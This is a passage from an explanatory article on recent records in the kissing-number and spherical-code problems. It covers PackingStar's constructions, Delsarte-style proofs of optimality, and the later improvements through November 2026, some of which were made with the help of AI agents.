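This set contains 32 vectors along the 16 coordinate axes, two in opposite directions on each axis. The other 256 have entries of 1/4 or −1/4 in all 16 positions. Their signs follow the Nordstrom–Robinson code, a list of 256 sign patterns in which any two differ in at least six positions. Any two of these 256 vectors therefore agree in at most ten positions, so their cosine is at most (10 − 6)/16 = 1/4. The cosine between one of them and an axis vector is 1/4 or −1/4.

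To build the 17-dimensional arrangement, take two copies of this set, A and B. Each vector a in A becomes (√(8/9) a, 1/3), and each vector b in B becomes (√(8/9) b, −1/3). The poles are (0, 1) and (0, −1). There are four kinds of pair to check:

| Pair of vectors | Largest possible cosine |
|---|---|
| Same layer | 8/9 × 1/4 + 1/9 = 1/3 |
| Different layers | 8/9 × 1/2 − 1/9 = 1/3 |
| Layer and pole | 1/3 |
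| Two poles | −1 |

The second row requires every cosine between A and B to be at most 1/2, so together they must form a kissing configuration of 576 vectors in 16 dimensions. Several rotations of A relative to B satisfy this. Version 3 mentions three arrangements of 578, and the revised text gives four.

In the most symmetrical of the four, both copies lie inside the record 16-dimensional kissing configuration, which has 4,320 vectors. Since 4,320 is 15 × 288, Ma and colleagues asked whether the configuration splits into 15 copies of the set. An exhaustive computer search showed that at most 12 copies fit without overlapping. The remaining vectors form 27 blocks of 32, which are related to each other in the same pattern as the 27 vectors described next.

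According to version 3, the layered structure is strong evidence that 578 is the maximum. The structure limits arrangements of this form, because 288 is the proven maximum for each layer. But a larger arrangement might not have two poles or might place its vectors at other heights.

### A triangle and 27 vectors: 81

The Schläfli configuration is a set of 27 vectors in six dimensions. Its name refers to Ludwig Schläfli, a Swiss mathematician who studied the 27 straight lines on certain curved surfaces. Each vector has a cosine of 1/4 with 16 of the others and −1/2 with the remaining ten. (Together with their opposites, these 27 vectors form the 54 extra vectors in the 13-dimensional arrangement.)

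PackingStar's most symmetrical set of 81 combines the 27 Schläfli vectors with the three corners of an equilateral triangle. Multiplying each of a Schläfli vector's six entries by each of a corner's two coordinates gives 12 numbers, which form a vector in 12 dimensions. There are 27 × 3 = 81 such vectors.

The cosine between two of them is the product of the cosine between the Schläfli vectors and the cosine between the corners, where identical vectors have a cosine of 1. Two different corners have a cosine of −1/2. The possible products are:

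| Schläfli vectors | Same corner | Different corners |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | – | −1/2 |
| Cosine 1/4 | 1/4 | −1/8 |
| Cosine −1/2 | −1/2 | 1/4 |

No two vectors have a cosine above 1/4, and no vector has its opposite in the set. Each vector has a cosine of 1/4 with 36 others, −1/8 with 32 and −1/2 with 12.

This set has 311,040 symmetries, which can carry any of its vectors to any other. PackingStar also found less symmetrical sets of 81 vectors with the same three cosines, and Ma and colleagues count at least 31 different sets in total. In all of them, every vector has the same number of neighbours at each angle. If the vectors were particles on a sphere that repelled each other with a force depending only on distance, the sideways forces on each particle would cancel out.

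The bound of 81 may no longer be the best. In a table in their revised text, Ma and colleagues mark this configuration as not the largest possible for its cosine limit. If that is right, at least 82 vectors fit in 12 dimensions when other cosines up to 1/4 are allowed. The mark may be a mistake, because their list of new records still gives 81. The sets of 405 and 567 do not have this mark.

### The chain from 27 to 891

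The records for the limit 1/4 in dimensions 12, 20 and 21 all come from a set of 891 vectors in 22 dimensions, which mathematicians already knew and which is the largest possible for this limit. Each record consists of the vectors in that set that lie in a suitable lower-dimensional space through the centre.

| Dimension | 6 | 12 | 18 | 20 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors | 27 | 81 | 243 | 405 | 567 | 891 |

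Each set in the table contains a copy of the one before it. All the sizes follow the formula 81n/(24 − n), where n is the dimension. In 20 dimensions, for example, it gives 81 × 20/4 = 405.

The 891 vectors contain 693 copies of the Schläfli configuration, and any two copies share either three vectors or none. Some trios of copies with no shared vectors form a set of 81 vectors in 12 dimensions. Nine copies can similarly form a set of 243 in 18 dimensions. Two sets of 243 that share a set of 81 contain 243 + 243 − 81 = 405 vectors in total, which span 20 dimensions. The other 486 vectors form three groups of 162, and adding any one group to the 405 gives a set of 567 in 21 dimensions.

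The old records of 79, 378 and 554 were therefore smaller than sets contained in a known configuration. Cutting the 891 vectors along the right spaces would have given the new bounds without reinforcement learning. PackingStar reached the same sizes by building up Gram matrices with three permitted cosines.

Ma and colleagues then made this kind of cutting into a separate search method called genealogy. It starts from a large known configuration and looks for spaces that contain many of its vectors or especially regular sets of them. The search uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidates. By filling gaps in some of the resulting pieces, the researchers found 25 more lower bounds for other angle limits. In 17 dimensions with a largest cosine of 5/13, the bound rose about 34 per cent, from 768 to 1,026. Such a large jump suggests that few people had searched seriously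 at that angle.

### The Fischer group and a code in 78 dimensions

The 891 vectors also led Ma and colleagues to a code of 142,155 vectors in 78 dimensions. Its symmetries come from the Fischer group Fi22.

A group is a collection of operations, such as rotations or ways of shuffling cards, in which doing one operation after another always gives an operation in the collection, and every operation can be undone. The German mathematician Bernd Fischer studied groups whose operations can all be built from swaps. If two swaps involve four different cards, their order does not matter. If they share one card, doing the first and then the second, three times over, restores the original order. Around 1970, Fischer looked for other groups built from operations that behave like this and discovered three exceptional ones. The smallest, Fi22, has about 65 trillion operations. Of these, 3,510 behave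 like swaps, and each of them can be done before or after any of 693 others with the same result.

The number 693 also appears as the number of Schläfli configurations in the set of 891 vectors. The symmetries of that set come from a smaller relative of Fi22, sometimes called Fi21, whose 693 swap-like operations correspond to these configurations. Ma and colleagues guessed that the pattern would continue for Fi22, with a code made of 3,510 overlapping copies of the 891 vectors, one for each of Fi22's swap-like operations.

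They could calculate the size of this code before they had any of its vectors. Suppose that two copies share a Schläfli configuration of 27 vectors if the order of their swaps does not matter, and share nothing otherwise. Each copy then shares 27 vectors with each of 693 others. Each of its 891 vectors therefore lies in 693 × 27/891 = 21 other copies, or 22 copies in total. The 3,510 copies must then contain 3,510 × 891/22 = 142,155 distinct vectors.

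Published tables of finite groups list a collection of 142,155 objects that the group Fi22 rearranges. Ma and colleagues used this collection to construct one vector in 78 dimensions whose images under the group form the code. The cosines of the angles between distinct vectors in the code are −1/2, −5/16, −1/8, 1/16 and 1/4. PackingStar's matrix game inspired this work but did not produce the code.

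The code is not the largest possible for the limit 1/4, because Ma and colleagues found gaps in it where another vector fits. It is unusual because every vector u in it has exactly 154 others at 120 degrees to it, the most that the limit allows. If v and w are two of these, their cosine is at most 1/4, so their components perpendicular to u are at least 90 degrees apart. In the 77 dimensions perpendicular to u, at most 2 × 77 = 154 directions can be that far apart. The sets of 27 and 891 also reach their maximums, which are ten and 42.

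Ma and colleagues ask whether this is the only set of vectors in 78 dimensions that reaches the maximum of 154 everywhere and has no cosine above 1/4. If so, these two angle conditions alone would determine the group Fi22.

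## Which of the arrangements are proved to be the largest possible?

Ma and colleagues prove that four of their record arrangements are the largest possible, but only among arrangements that use the same three cosines. These are the sets of 81, 405, 567 and 352 vectors found under stricter angle limits. Anyone can check that the other records are valid arrangements, but none has been proved to be the largest possible.

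### Checking that an arrangement is valid

Ma and colleagues keep their configurations in a public GitHub repository, along with the programs they used to check them. For the sets of 496 Leech vectors, the checking program stores each vector as 24 whole numbers with a squared length of 32, so it never has to round. It then confirms that none of the 122,760 pairs in each set has an inner product above 8, since the limit is 1/4 of the squared length.

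Version 3 of the preprint says that all the results have been independently validated, but it doesn't say by whom. It also says that they are in the standard databases, which are Cohn's two tables.

The table of spherical codes lists the best arrangements known, but most of them have not been proved optimal. Henry Cohn does not accept every published claim for the table. He left out two records from Ericson and Zinoviev's 2001 book because one construction, which was supposed to give 80 points in 7 dimensions, describes only 78, and he could not get the other to work.

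### How the Delsarte bound works

Ma and colleagues prove their upper bounds with a method that goes back to Philippe Delsarte in the early 1970s. *Kissing Numbers, Sphere Packings, and Some Unexpected Proofs* (Pfender and Ziegler, 2004) gives a proof of the method that takes less than a page.

The idea works in a very small case. If N unit vectors have pairwise cosines of at most −1/2, the entries of their Gram matrix add up to the squared length of the vectors' sum, which can't be negative. The diagonal entries add up to N, and each of the other N(N − 1) entries is at most −1/2. So N − N(N − 1)/2 is at least 0, which means N is at most 3.

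Delsarte's method applies a polynomial f to every entry before adding. For this we need polynomials whose totals can never be negative, and the Gegenbauer polynomials have this property. There is one of each degree k, written Q_k, and it equals 1 at t = 1. To define them, let t be the cosine between a fixed vector and a random point on the sphere. The average of Q_j(t)Q_k(t) must then be zero whenever j and k differ. In n dimensions the first four are:

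- Q₀ = 1
- Q₁ = t
- Q₂ = (nt² − 1)/(n − 1)
- Q₃ = ((n + 2)t³ − 3t)/(n − 1)

Isaac Schoenberg showed that applying Q_k to every entry of a Gram matrix and adding the results never gives a negative total. This is because Q_k of the cosine between x and y equals a positive constant times a sum of products S(x)S(y), for certain fixed functions S on the sphere. Adding over all pairs turns each product into the square of a single sum, which can't be negative. For Q₁ the functions are the coordinates, which gives the argument in the small case above. For Q₂ it follows that the squared cosines add up to at least N²/n, with equality only when the vectors are spread evenly over all directions.

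Now write f as f₀Q₀ + f₁Q₁ + f₂Q₂ + …, and suppose that f₀ is positive and no other coefficient is negative. We can estimate the total of f over all N² entries in two ways:

- The Q₀ part contributes exactly f₀N² and the other parts contribute nothing negative, so the total is at least f₀N².
- The diagonal contributes N f(1). If f is at most 0 at every allowed cosine, the other entries add nothing positive, so the total is at most N f(1).

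Together these give N ≤ f(1)/f₀. The number f₀ is the average of f over the sphere, because every Gegenbauer polynomial except the constant one averages to zero.

In 8 dimensions, the cosines between distinct vectors in the best kissing configuration, which has 240 vectors, are −1, −1/2, 0 and 1/2. Pfender and Ziegler use the polynomial f(t) = (t + 1)(t + 1/2)²t²(t − 1/2), which is zero at all four. Here f(1) = 9/4 and f₀ = 3/320, so the bound is exactly 240. Because two of the factors are squared, f is at most 0 everywhere from −1 to 1/2, so the proof covers every kissing configuration in 8 dimensions.

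### The sets of 81, 405 and 567

These three sets have the cosines −1/2, −1/8 and 1/4. The simplest polynomial that is zero at all three is

f(t) = (t + 1/2)(t + 1/8)(t − 1/4) = t³ + 3t²/8 − 3t/32 − 1/64.

Over the sphere, t and t³ average to zero. The average of t² is 1/n, because the squares of a unit vector's n coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average. So f₀ = 3/(8n) − 1/64, and f(1) = 3/2 × 9/8 × 3/4 = 81/64. Dividing f(1) by f₀ gives 81n/(24 − n), which matches the sizes of these sets.

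The bound is valid only if the coefficients have the right signs, and they do:

| Dimension | f₀ | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ | f(1)/f₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1/64 | 27/224 | 11/32 | 11/14 | 81 |
| 20 | 1/320 | 15/352 | 57/160 | 19/22 | 405 |
| 21 | 1/448 | 27/736 | 5/14 | 20/23 | 567 |

This is Theorem 1 of the revised version. The argument stops working in 24 dimensions, where f₀ reaches zero.

Because the sets meet the bound exactly, there is no slack anywhere in the argument, and the totals for Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃ must all be zero. That fixes how many neighbours each vector has at each angle. In 12 dimensions, suppose a vector has a cosine of 1/4 with a others, −1/8 with b and −1/2 with c. Then

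- a + b + c = 80
- a/4 − b/8 − c/2 = −1
- a/16 + b/64 + c/4 = 81/12 − 1

The only solution is a = 36, b = 32 and c = 12. This explains why the 31 or more different sets of 81 all have the same neighbour counts, although most have much less symmetry than the best one.

### Other cosines escape the proof

Unlike the polynomial for 8 dimensions, this one has no squared factors, so it changes sign at each of the three cosines. It is negative below −1/2, positive between −1/2 and −1/8, and negative again between −1/8 and 1/4. At −1/4, for example, it equals 1/64, so a pair of vectors with that cosine adds to the total and the second estimate fails.

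The proof goes slightly further than the theorem, ruling out any larger arrangement with no angle between about 97.2 and 120 degrees. But a larger arrangement would not need many such angles. For 82 vectors in 12 dimensions, the off-diagonal entries would have to add up to at least 82/64. Between −1/2 and −1/8, f never exceeds 0.0203, so at least 32 of the 3,321 pairs, or about 1 per cent, would need an angle in that range. The theorem is therefore compatible with the mark in Ma and colleagues' table that suggests 81 is not the maximum for the limit 1/4.

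Squaring the first two factors repairs the proof but usually makes the bound worse. The resulting polynomial, (t + 1/2)²(t + 1/8)²(t − 1/4), is never positive for cosines up to 1/4, and its coefficients have the right signs in these dimensions.

| Dimension | Largest set with the three cosines | Bound for all cosines up to 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 81 | 168 |
| 20 | 405 | 646 |
| 21 | 567 | 758 |
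| 22 | 891 | 891 |

In 22 dimensions the bound equals the size of the known set, 891, which proves that this set is the largest for this limit whatever cosines are allowed. In the other three dimensions there is still a wide gap between the bound and the size of the known set, though other polynomials can narrow it. In 12 dimensions, (t + 1)(t + 1/4)²(t − 1/4) gives a bound of 131, still 50 more than PackingStar found.

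The ordinary kissing problem in 4 dimensions shows how much easier the restricted question can be. The 24 vectors of the best configuration have the cosines −1, −1/2, 0 and 1/2. For that list, (t + 1)(t + 1/2)t(t − 1/2) has f(1) = 3/2 and f₀ = 1/16, so the bound f(1)/f₀ is exactly 24 after a few lines of algebra. Pfender and Ziegler report that without the restriction, the best polynomial gives a bound of 25. Musin lowered the bound to 24 in 2003 with a new method. He let f be positive for cosines near −1 and bounded the contribution of those cosines separately, using the fact that only a few spheres fit into the region almost opposite any given one.

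Ma and colleagues say that the unrestricted problems remain open, but that the symmetry of their sets, the recurring cosines and the matching bounds suggest the same sets may be optimal there too. The symmetry is weak evidence, because a highly regular set may not be the largest even for its own cosines. An example in their supplement has 146,880 vectors in 32 dimensions, with only the cosines −1, −1/2, −1/4, 0, 1/4 and 1/2. The 196,560 Leech vectors use the same six values and fit into 24 of the 32 dimensions, and the other eight have room for 240 more.

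### Two lists of cosines in 22 dimensions

The 352 vectors in 22 dimensions have the cosines −1, −1/5 and 1/5. Here we take

f(t) = (t + 1)(t + 1/5)(t − 1/5) = t³ + t² − t/25 − 1/25.

Here f(1) = 2 × 6/5 × 4/5 = 48/25 and f₀ = 1/22 − 1/25 = 3/550, so the bound is exactly 352. The other coefficients, 17/200, 21/22 and 7/8, are all positive. This result is Theorem 2. Ma and colleagues note that the 176 lines behind these vectors were already known as an "equiangular tight frame", whose definition implies that the set is optimal for its cosines.

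This polynomial is positive between −1 and −1/5, so the proof does not apply to arrangements with angles between about 101.5 and 180 degrees. Squaring the factor t + 1/5 extends the proof to every cosine up to 1/5 but raises the bound to 465.

Ma and colleagues also considered an alternative list, −3/5, −1/5 and 1/5. Delsarte's method gives an upper bound of 371 for this list, so it doesn't rule out an arrangement larger than 352. They then used a stronger method by Christine Bachoc and Frank Vallentin, the three-point semidefinite bound, which lowered the bound to 336 and so ruled this out.

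The stronger method uses triples of vectors, so it captures restrictions that Delsarte's method misses by using only pairs. For example, three unit vectors with pairwise cosines u, v and t can exist only if 1 + 2uvt − u² − v² − t² is at least 0. If all three cosines are −3/5, this expression equals −0.512, so no three vectors can all be at that angle to one another.

To use the triples, fix one vector z and remove from every other vector its component along z. Suppose x and y have cosines u and v with z, and t with each other. What is left of them then has the cosine

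(t − uv)/√((1 − u²)(1 − v²)).

These remainders lie in n − 1 dimensions, where Schoenberg's result applies again. Each remainder can have a weight that depends on its vector's cosine with z. With these weights, positive semidefinite matrices replace some of the non-negative coefficients. A computer searches for the matrices that give the lowest bound, a kind of search called semidefinite programming.

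The bound of 336 in 22 dimensions can't be improved, because a known set of 336 vectors in 21 dimensions has exactly these cosines and also fits on the equator of the sphere in 22 dimensions. In 21 dimensions, the polynomial (t + 3/5)(t + 1/5)(t − 1/5) gives an upper bound of 336. So the largest set with these cosines has 336 vectors in both 21 and 22 dimensions.

The evidence for 336 in 22 dimensions is harder to check than the rest. The solver uses very precise but rounded numbers. For the set of 81, it returned a bound of 81 plus about 10⁻¹⁸. Since the number of vectors must be whole, this rules out more than 81, provided that the solution really satisfies every condition. Ma and colleagues follow a framework by Cohn, de Laat and Leijenhorst that can turn such a solution into an exact one, but they say this step is not strictly necessary. *Data for "Optimality of spherical codes via exact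 semidefinite programming bounds"*, by the same three mathematicians, includes a 240-megabyte file on spherical codes and a short program for verification.

Rounding is not a concern for the sets of 81, 405, 567 and 352, because the same bounds can be proved by hand with the polynomials above. The bound of 336 has no such proof, and the revised version's table of semidefinite results covers only the other four cases.

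### The records with no such proof

Ma and colleagues state no theorem that the other three records under stricter limits, the sets of 252, 578 and 704, are the largest possible. For the 252 vectors in 14 dimensions, the most symmetrical versions have the cosines −1, −1/3, 0 and 1/3. The polynomial (t + 1)(t + 1/3)t(t − 1/3) gives an upper bound of 325, well above 252. The 13-dimensional arrangement of 1,146 has not been proved to be the largest possible either, even among rational arrangements.

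No one has proved that any of the ordinary kissing number records in dimensions 25 to 31 is the largest possible. PackingStar's configurations are not, because Takhanov and Yun have found larger ones in all seven dimensions. There is no proof that these larger arrangements are optimal either.

Leech lifting also produces arrangements that are badly suited to Delsarte's method. For the bound to be exact with a positive f₂, the vectors must be spread evenly over all directions. PackingStar's 25-dimensional configuration has 197,056 unit vectors, so an even share of their total squared length would be about 7,882 for each of the 25 coordinate directions. The 25th direction gets only about 331, because just 992 vectors have a component in it, and each has a third of its squared length there. Any polynomial with a positive f₂ must therefore give a bound larger than the number of vectors in the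 configuration, even if the polynomial is at most 0 at every cosine that occurs.

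## Do the February 2026 records still stand?

The February 2026 records no longer stand. In September 2026, Takhanov and Yun published larger arrangements in all seven dimensions from 25 to 31, made by adding one to four spheres to each of PackingStar's configurations. By the end of that month, other people had made much bigger improvements in dimensions 25 and 27, where the best arrangements now have 524 and 1,523 more spheres than PackingStar's. PackingStar had improved on the 2016 records in those dimensions by only 8 and 68 spheres.

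| Dimension | PackingStar | Takhanov and Yun | Spheres added | What they moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 197,056 | 197,058 | 2 | Tilted vectors, toward the equator |
| 26 | 198,550 | 198,552 | 2 | Tilted vectors and auxiliary block together |
| 27 | 200,044 | 200,046 | 2 | Tilted vectors and auxiliary block together |
| 28 | 204,520 | 204,522 | 2 | Tilted vectors and auxiliary block together |
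| 29 | 209,496 | 209,497 | 1 | Tilted vectors and auxiliary block together |
| 30 | 220,440 | 220,442 | 2 | Extra coordinates of the tilted vectors, then the tilted vectors as a whole |
| 31 | 238,350 | 238,354 | 4 | Extra coordinates of the tilted vectors |

### Turning one block against the other

PackingStar's arrangements have spare room between the untouched Leech vectors and the tilted and auxiliary ones, because no cosine between the two groups exceeds 1/√6, or about 0.41.

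Takhanov and Yun keep the untouched vectors still and rotate all the others as one rigid block. This doesn't change any cosine inside the block, so only pairs with one vector from each part need checking. The cosine of every such pair is at least 1/2 − 1/√6, or about 0.092, below the limit of 1/2. A rotation is therefore safe if it moves no unit vector by more than this distance, which allows angles of up to about 5.3 degrees.

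A new sphere fits only where a gap in the untouched part lines up with a gap in the block. Takhanov and Yun's program varied the rotation and the new sphere's direction together to minimize the largest cosine between the new vector and the existing ones. In 26 dimensions it reduced this cosine to about 0.485, below the limit of 0.5. In dimensions 26, 27 and 28 the opposite direction was also free, so each arrangement gained two spheres.

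The program left almost no room between the two parts. In 26 dimensions, the largest cosine between an untouched vector and a rotated one is about 0.49999998, just under the limit of 0.5, so Takhanov and Yun calculated bounds on the rounding errors before accepting the result. The same search found no suitable rotation in dimensions 25, 30 and 31, but this doesn't prove that none exists.

### Two poles in dimension 25

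The improvement in 25 dimensions uses PackingStar's set of 496 Leech vectors and needs no further computer search. The tilted vectors can lie at any height h from 1/2 to 1/√3 above and below the equator (latitudes of 30 to about 35.3 degrees). PackingStar used h = 1/√3. Takhanov and Yun looked for a height that would leave room for a sphere at each pole.

The cosine between a pole and a tilted vector on the same side is h, so h can be at most 1/2. Since 1/2 is also the lower end of the range, h must be exactly 1/2. The poles are opposite each other and at right angles to the vectors on the equator, so they cause no other conflicts. The arrangement has 196,064 untouched vectors, 992 tilted ones and two poles, or 197,058 in total.

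This refutes the conjecture in version 3 of the PackingStar preprint that 197,056 might be the maximum. It does not settle whether a set of Leech vectors with cosines of at most 1/4 can have more than 496 members. The two poles were also available in 2011, when the same change would have raised the 25-dimensional record from 197,040 to 197,042.

### Dimensions 30 and 31

In 31 dimensions, Takhanov and Yun rotated only the seven extra coordinates of the tilted vectors. This changes the tilted vectors' cosines with the 126 auxiliary vectors, but not with each other or with the untouched vectors.

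The auxiliary vectors leave 56 equally deep gaps in the seven extra dimensions. If v is the direction of one of these gaps and u is a unit vector in the original 24 dimensions, then (u/2, √3v/2) and (−u/2, √3v/2) are candidates for two new spheres. The cosine of the angle between them is −1/4 + 3/4 = 1/2, so the spheres touch without overlapping. Both candidates are also far enough from all the untouched and auxiliary vectors, so they only have to avoid the tilted vectors. The program found a rotation and suitable choices of u for two opposite gaps, which adds four new spheres.

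In 30 dimensions, Takhanov and Yun needed both kinds of rotation. They first rotated the six extra coordinates of the tilted vectors, which freed those vectors from contact with the auxiliary block. They then turned the tilted vectors as a whole by up to about 15 degrees. This is well beyond the safe 5.3 degrees, so they had to check the untouched and tilted vectors again, but only the pairs that came from Leech vectors with a cosine of 1/2. All the other pairs had enough room. The resulting arrangement had space for two more spheres in opposite directions.

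### An autonomous system in nineteen dimensions

*Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions*, dated 25 September 2026, reports new bounds in dimensions 25, 27, 32 to 39, 43, 45 and 49 to 55. Its sixteen authors, at Zhejiang University in China, used Qiushi Engine, a system of several AI agents that they had earlier applied to optical experiments. The team says the system carried out the searches, the mathematical analysis and the checking. The system varied its search method, representing the problem differently for different groups of dimensions.

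The system improved the bounds in only two of the seven dimensions where PackingStar had set records, adding one sphere in dimension 25 and one in dimension 27. It started from arrangements already much larger than Takhanov and Yun's. Alexey Kravatskiy's public repository had one with 197,579 spheres in 25 dimensions, and a contributor named Lindow supplied one with 201,566 in 27.

The 25-dimensional arrangement avoids a restriction that had applied since 2011. Earlier constructions moved each chosen Leech vector straight up and straight down, which brought the chosen vectors closer together, so the cosine between any two of them could be at most 1/4. Kravatskiy's arrangement includes a layer of 552 Leech vectors that all have the same cosine, √6/4 or about 0.61, with one direction e. We can turn this whole layer upward as a rigid body and turn a second copy downward. This doesn't change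 the cosines within either copy, so cosines of 1/2 are allowed.

To see that the two copies fit together, divide the squared length of each vector into 3/8 along e and 5/8 at right angles to it. Turning the layer changes the 3/8 into 1/8 along e and 1/4 in the new dimension. If two Leech vectors have a cosine of c, the upper copy of one and the lower copy of the other have a cosine of

c − 3/8 + 1/8 − 1/4 = c − 1/2.

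This is 1/2 for two copies of the same vector and at most 0 for different vectors. Both copies are at height 1/2, so the poles still fit. Because the layer has moved off the equator, another sphere fits at e. This step alone gives 196,560 + 552 + 3 = 197,115 spheres, more than PackingStar found. The full arrangement has another 464 pairs of tilted vectors, which bring the total to 197,579.

Qiushi Engine then turned the layer of 552 vectors on the opposite side, which was still on the equator, north by about 5 degrees. This opened a gap to the south for one more sphere. Two of the existing tilted vectors were in the way, so the system replaced them and added the sphere, bringing the total to 197,580. The team proves that adding the sphere this way requires at least two replacements.

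In 27 dimensions, the arrangement has two sets of tilted vectors. The first uses 2,258 directions, each tilted in the three directions of a triangle. Most of these 2,258 are not Leech directions. 168 of the 2,258 don't require removing any Leech vector, and the other 2,090 require removing one each. With the 12 auxiliary vectors, this gives 201,256 spheres. The second set replaces a further 311 Leech vectors with two tilted vectors each, adding 311 spheres. Lindow's version had replaced 310, and Qiushi Engine found a choice that replaces one more.

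These two arrangements show that a good result does not require PackingStar's sets of 496. The 25-dimensional arrangement cannot contain a full set of 496 lifted in the old way, because at most 464 of its 1,016 pairs can be directly above and below a Leech vector.

### Newer bounds above dimension 31

Within six weeks, two further papers had overtaken fourteen of Qiushi Engine's nineteen bounds. Lin (2026), in *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 32–35 and 37–39*, dated 22 October, improved seven of them. In six of these dimensions Lin used a construction that Yves Edel, Eric Rains and Neil Sloane had published in 1998. It has three layers, described here before scaling to unit length:

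- vectors whose nonzero entries are all 1 or −1, with signs that follow an error-correcting code;
- vectors with eight entries of 2 or −2 and an even number of minus signs, where the eight positions come from a list of permitted sets;
- vectors with two entries of 4 or −4.

The list contains sets of eight positions, any two of which can share at most four. Each set contributes 128 vectors, so a longer list gives a higher kissing bound. In 32 dimensions, the list had 1,117 sets in 1998 and 1,676 in Qiushi Engine's arrangement. Lin found 1,713, which raised the kissing bound from 347,584 to 352,320. The list can have at most 3,540 sets, so there may be room for much larger improvements.

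Lin chose the problems and directed the work. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, wrote and ran the searches and drafted the paper. It also proposed deleting a large part of the best list and rebuilding it. The first time, it kept 622 of 1,696 sets and had 1,706 three minutes later. A separate program then used whole numbers to compare every pair of vectors in every arrangement, including about 62 billion pairs in 32 dimensions.

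The largest gain was in 38 dimensions. Kravatskiy had built an arrangement there that left a 24-dimensional subspace empty. Qiushi Engine filled part of this space with 144 opposite pairs of second-shortest vectors from the Leech lattice. Claude proved that each of the 8,386,560 such pairs conflicts with exactly 11,178 others. Adding compatible pairs one at a time, in any order, until no more fit therefore gives at least 751. A better search found 6,855 pairs instead of 144, which raised the total from 591,900 to 605,322.

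Kamenetsky's *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (3 November 2026) starts from a 48-dimensional lattice with 52,416,000 shortest vectors. It places tilted vectors at height 1/2, as Takhanov and Yun did in 25 dimensions. At this height, two vectors can tilt in the same direction if the lattice vectors they come from have a cosine of at most 1/3. Allowing cosines up to 1/3 instead of 1/4 doesn't help with Leech vectors, which have no cosines between 1/4 and 1/2, but some pairs of vectors in the 48-dimensional lattice have a cosine of exactly 1/3.

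Qiushi Engine had used a set of 7,077 opposite pairs that satisfy this condition. Kamenetsky removed nine and added 125 to get 7,193. In 49 dimensions this gives 52,416,000 + 2 × 7,193 + 2 = 52,430,388 spheres. The construction for higher dimensions uses several rotated copies of the set, chosen to overlap as little as possible, and the bound reaches 60,057,914 in 61 dimensions. An AI agent on the Arena.ai platform wrote the code, ran the experiments and prepared the manuscript, while Kamenetsky proposed the approach and checked the verification program.

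The bound in 60 dimensions can probably rise again. The number of rotated copies depends on how many opposite pairs a 12-dimensional kissing configuration contains, and Kamenetsky used one with 378 pairs. The record of 841 vectors was unsuitable because it isn't antipodal, but one of the older arrangements of 840 is, which gives it 420 pairs.

Neither paper affected five of the nineteen bounds, those in dimensions 25, 27, 36, 43 and 45. In 43 dimensions, Qiushi Engine took all the shortest vectors of another 48-dimensional lattice that are perpendicular to a chosen five-dimensional space. These vectors form a kissing configuration, so the only difficulty was counting them. The lattice's shortest vectors are spread so evenly that the averages of certain polynomials over them match those over the whole sphere. The system used these equalities to set up equations for the count and obtained exactly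 2,553,792 without listing the vectors.

### Newer bounds below dimension 24

In March 2026, Ho raised the lower bound in 19 dimensions from 11,692 to 11,948 (*A new lower bound for the kissing number in 19 dimensions*). In June, Takhanov and colleagues published an arrangement of 841 spheres in 12 dimensions, breaking a record that had stood since 1971.

Ho kept the first 10,668 vectors of Cohn and Li's construction and chose the rest differently. In each of the remaining vectors, all 19 entries have the same absolute value and only the signs vary. If two of these vectors differ in d signs, the cosine of the angle between them is (19 − 2d)/19, so they are far enough apart if d is at least 5. Cohn and Li had used 1,024 of the 4,096 available sign patterns.

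Ho divided the 4,096 patterns into four groups, with no conflicts between patterns in different groups. Each group has 16 classes of 64 patterns, and patterns in the same class never conflict. We can label the classes in a group with four binary digits so that two classes conflict only if their labels differ in exactly one digit or in all four. Cohn and Li's code was linear, meaning that combining any two of its patterns gives another pattern in the code. A linear choice can include at most four classes from each group. Ho dropped this requirement and chose five:

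1000, 0100, 0010, 0001 and 1111.

Any two of these labels differ in two or three digits, so none of the classes conflict. This gives 4 × 5 × 64 = 1,280 vectors, 256 more than before. The same approach can't improve Cohn and Li's result in 20 dimensions, because Ho proved that their set of 2,048 patterns is already the largest possible.

By mid-October, a preprint published on GitHub by Felpix Studios had raised the 19-dimensional bound again, to 12,460. The same preprint gives 31,560 in 21 dimensions, and Kravatskiy's repository lists 8,358 in 18 dimensions. Of the five records that Cohn and Li set in 2024, only those in dimensions 17 and 20 remain.

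### The best lower bounds in November 2026

The archived edition of Cohn's table dates from January 2024, but he keeps a newer version online. When Lin consulted the online version on 22 October 2026, its entry for 32 dimensions was already an early version of Lin's own result. The table below gives the best bounds reported by 3 November 2026, combining the October values with those from the papers described above.

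| Dimension | Lower bound | Dimension | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 510 | 25 | 197,580 |
| 11 | 604 | 26 | 198,552 |
| 12 | 841 | 27 | 201,567 |
| 13 | 1,154 | 28 | 204,522 |
| 14 | 1,932 | 29 | 209,497 |
| 15 | 2,564 | 30 | 220,442 |
| 16 | 4,320 | 31 | 238,354 |
| 17 | 5,730 | 32 | 352,320 |
| 18 | 8,358 | 33 | 370,240 |
| 19 | 12,460 | 34 | 390,980 |
| 20 | 19,448 | 35 | 415,308 |
| 21 | 31,560 | 36 | 484,760 |
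| 22 | 49,896 | 37 | 499,816 |
| 23 | 93,150 | 38 | 605,322 |
| 24 | 196,560 | 39 | 768,916 |

The entries for dimensions 26 and 28 to 31 are the least certain to be current. These five bounds come from Takhanov and Yun, and larger arrangements may already be in Kravatskiy's repository, which covers dimensions 18 to 96. Even if they aren't, these bounds look easier to beat than most. The methods that added hundreds of spheres in dimensions 25 and 27 may also work in the neighbouring dimensions, and the bound rises by nearly half from dimension 31 to 32, which suggests that the arrangements just below 32 are far from the best possible.

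## How does PackingStar compare with other AI systems that improved constructions?

PackingStar has a narrower task than most AI systems that have improved mathematical constructions. It only looks for arrangements of vectors, whereas others look for algorithms, adjust coordinates or write their own search programs. In version 3 of the preprint, Ma and colleagues argued that PackingStar could succeed in high dimensions where coordinate-based search could not. Later results make that claim hard to defend, but PackingStar's approach still has some advantages.

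### AlphaTensor and FunSearch

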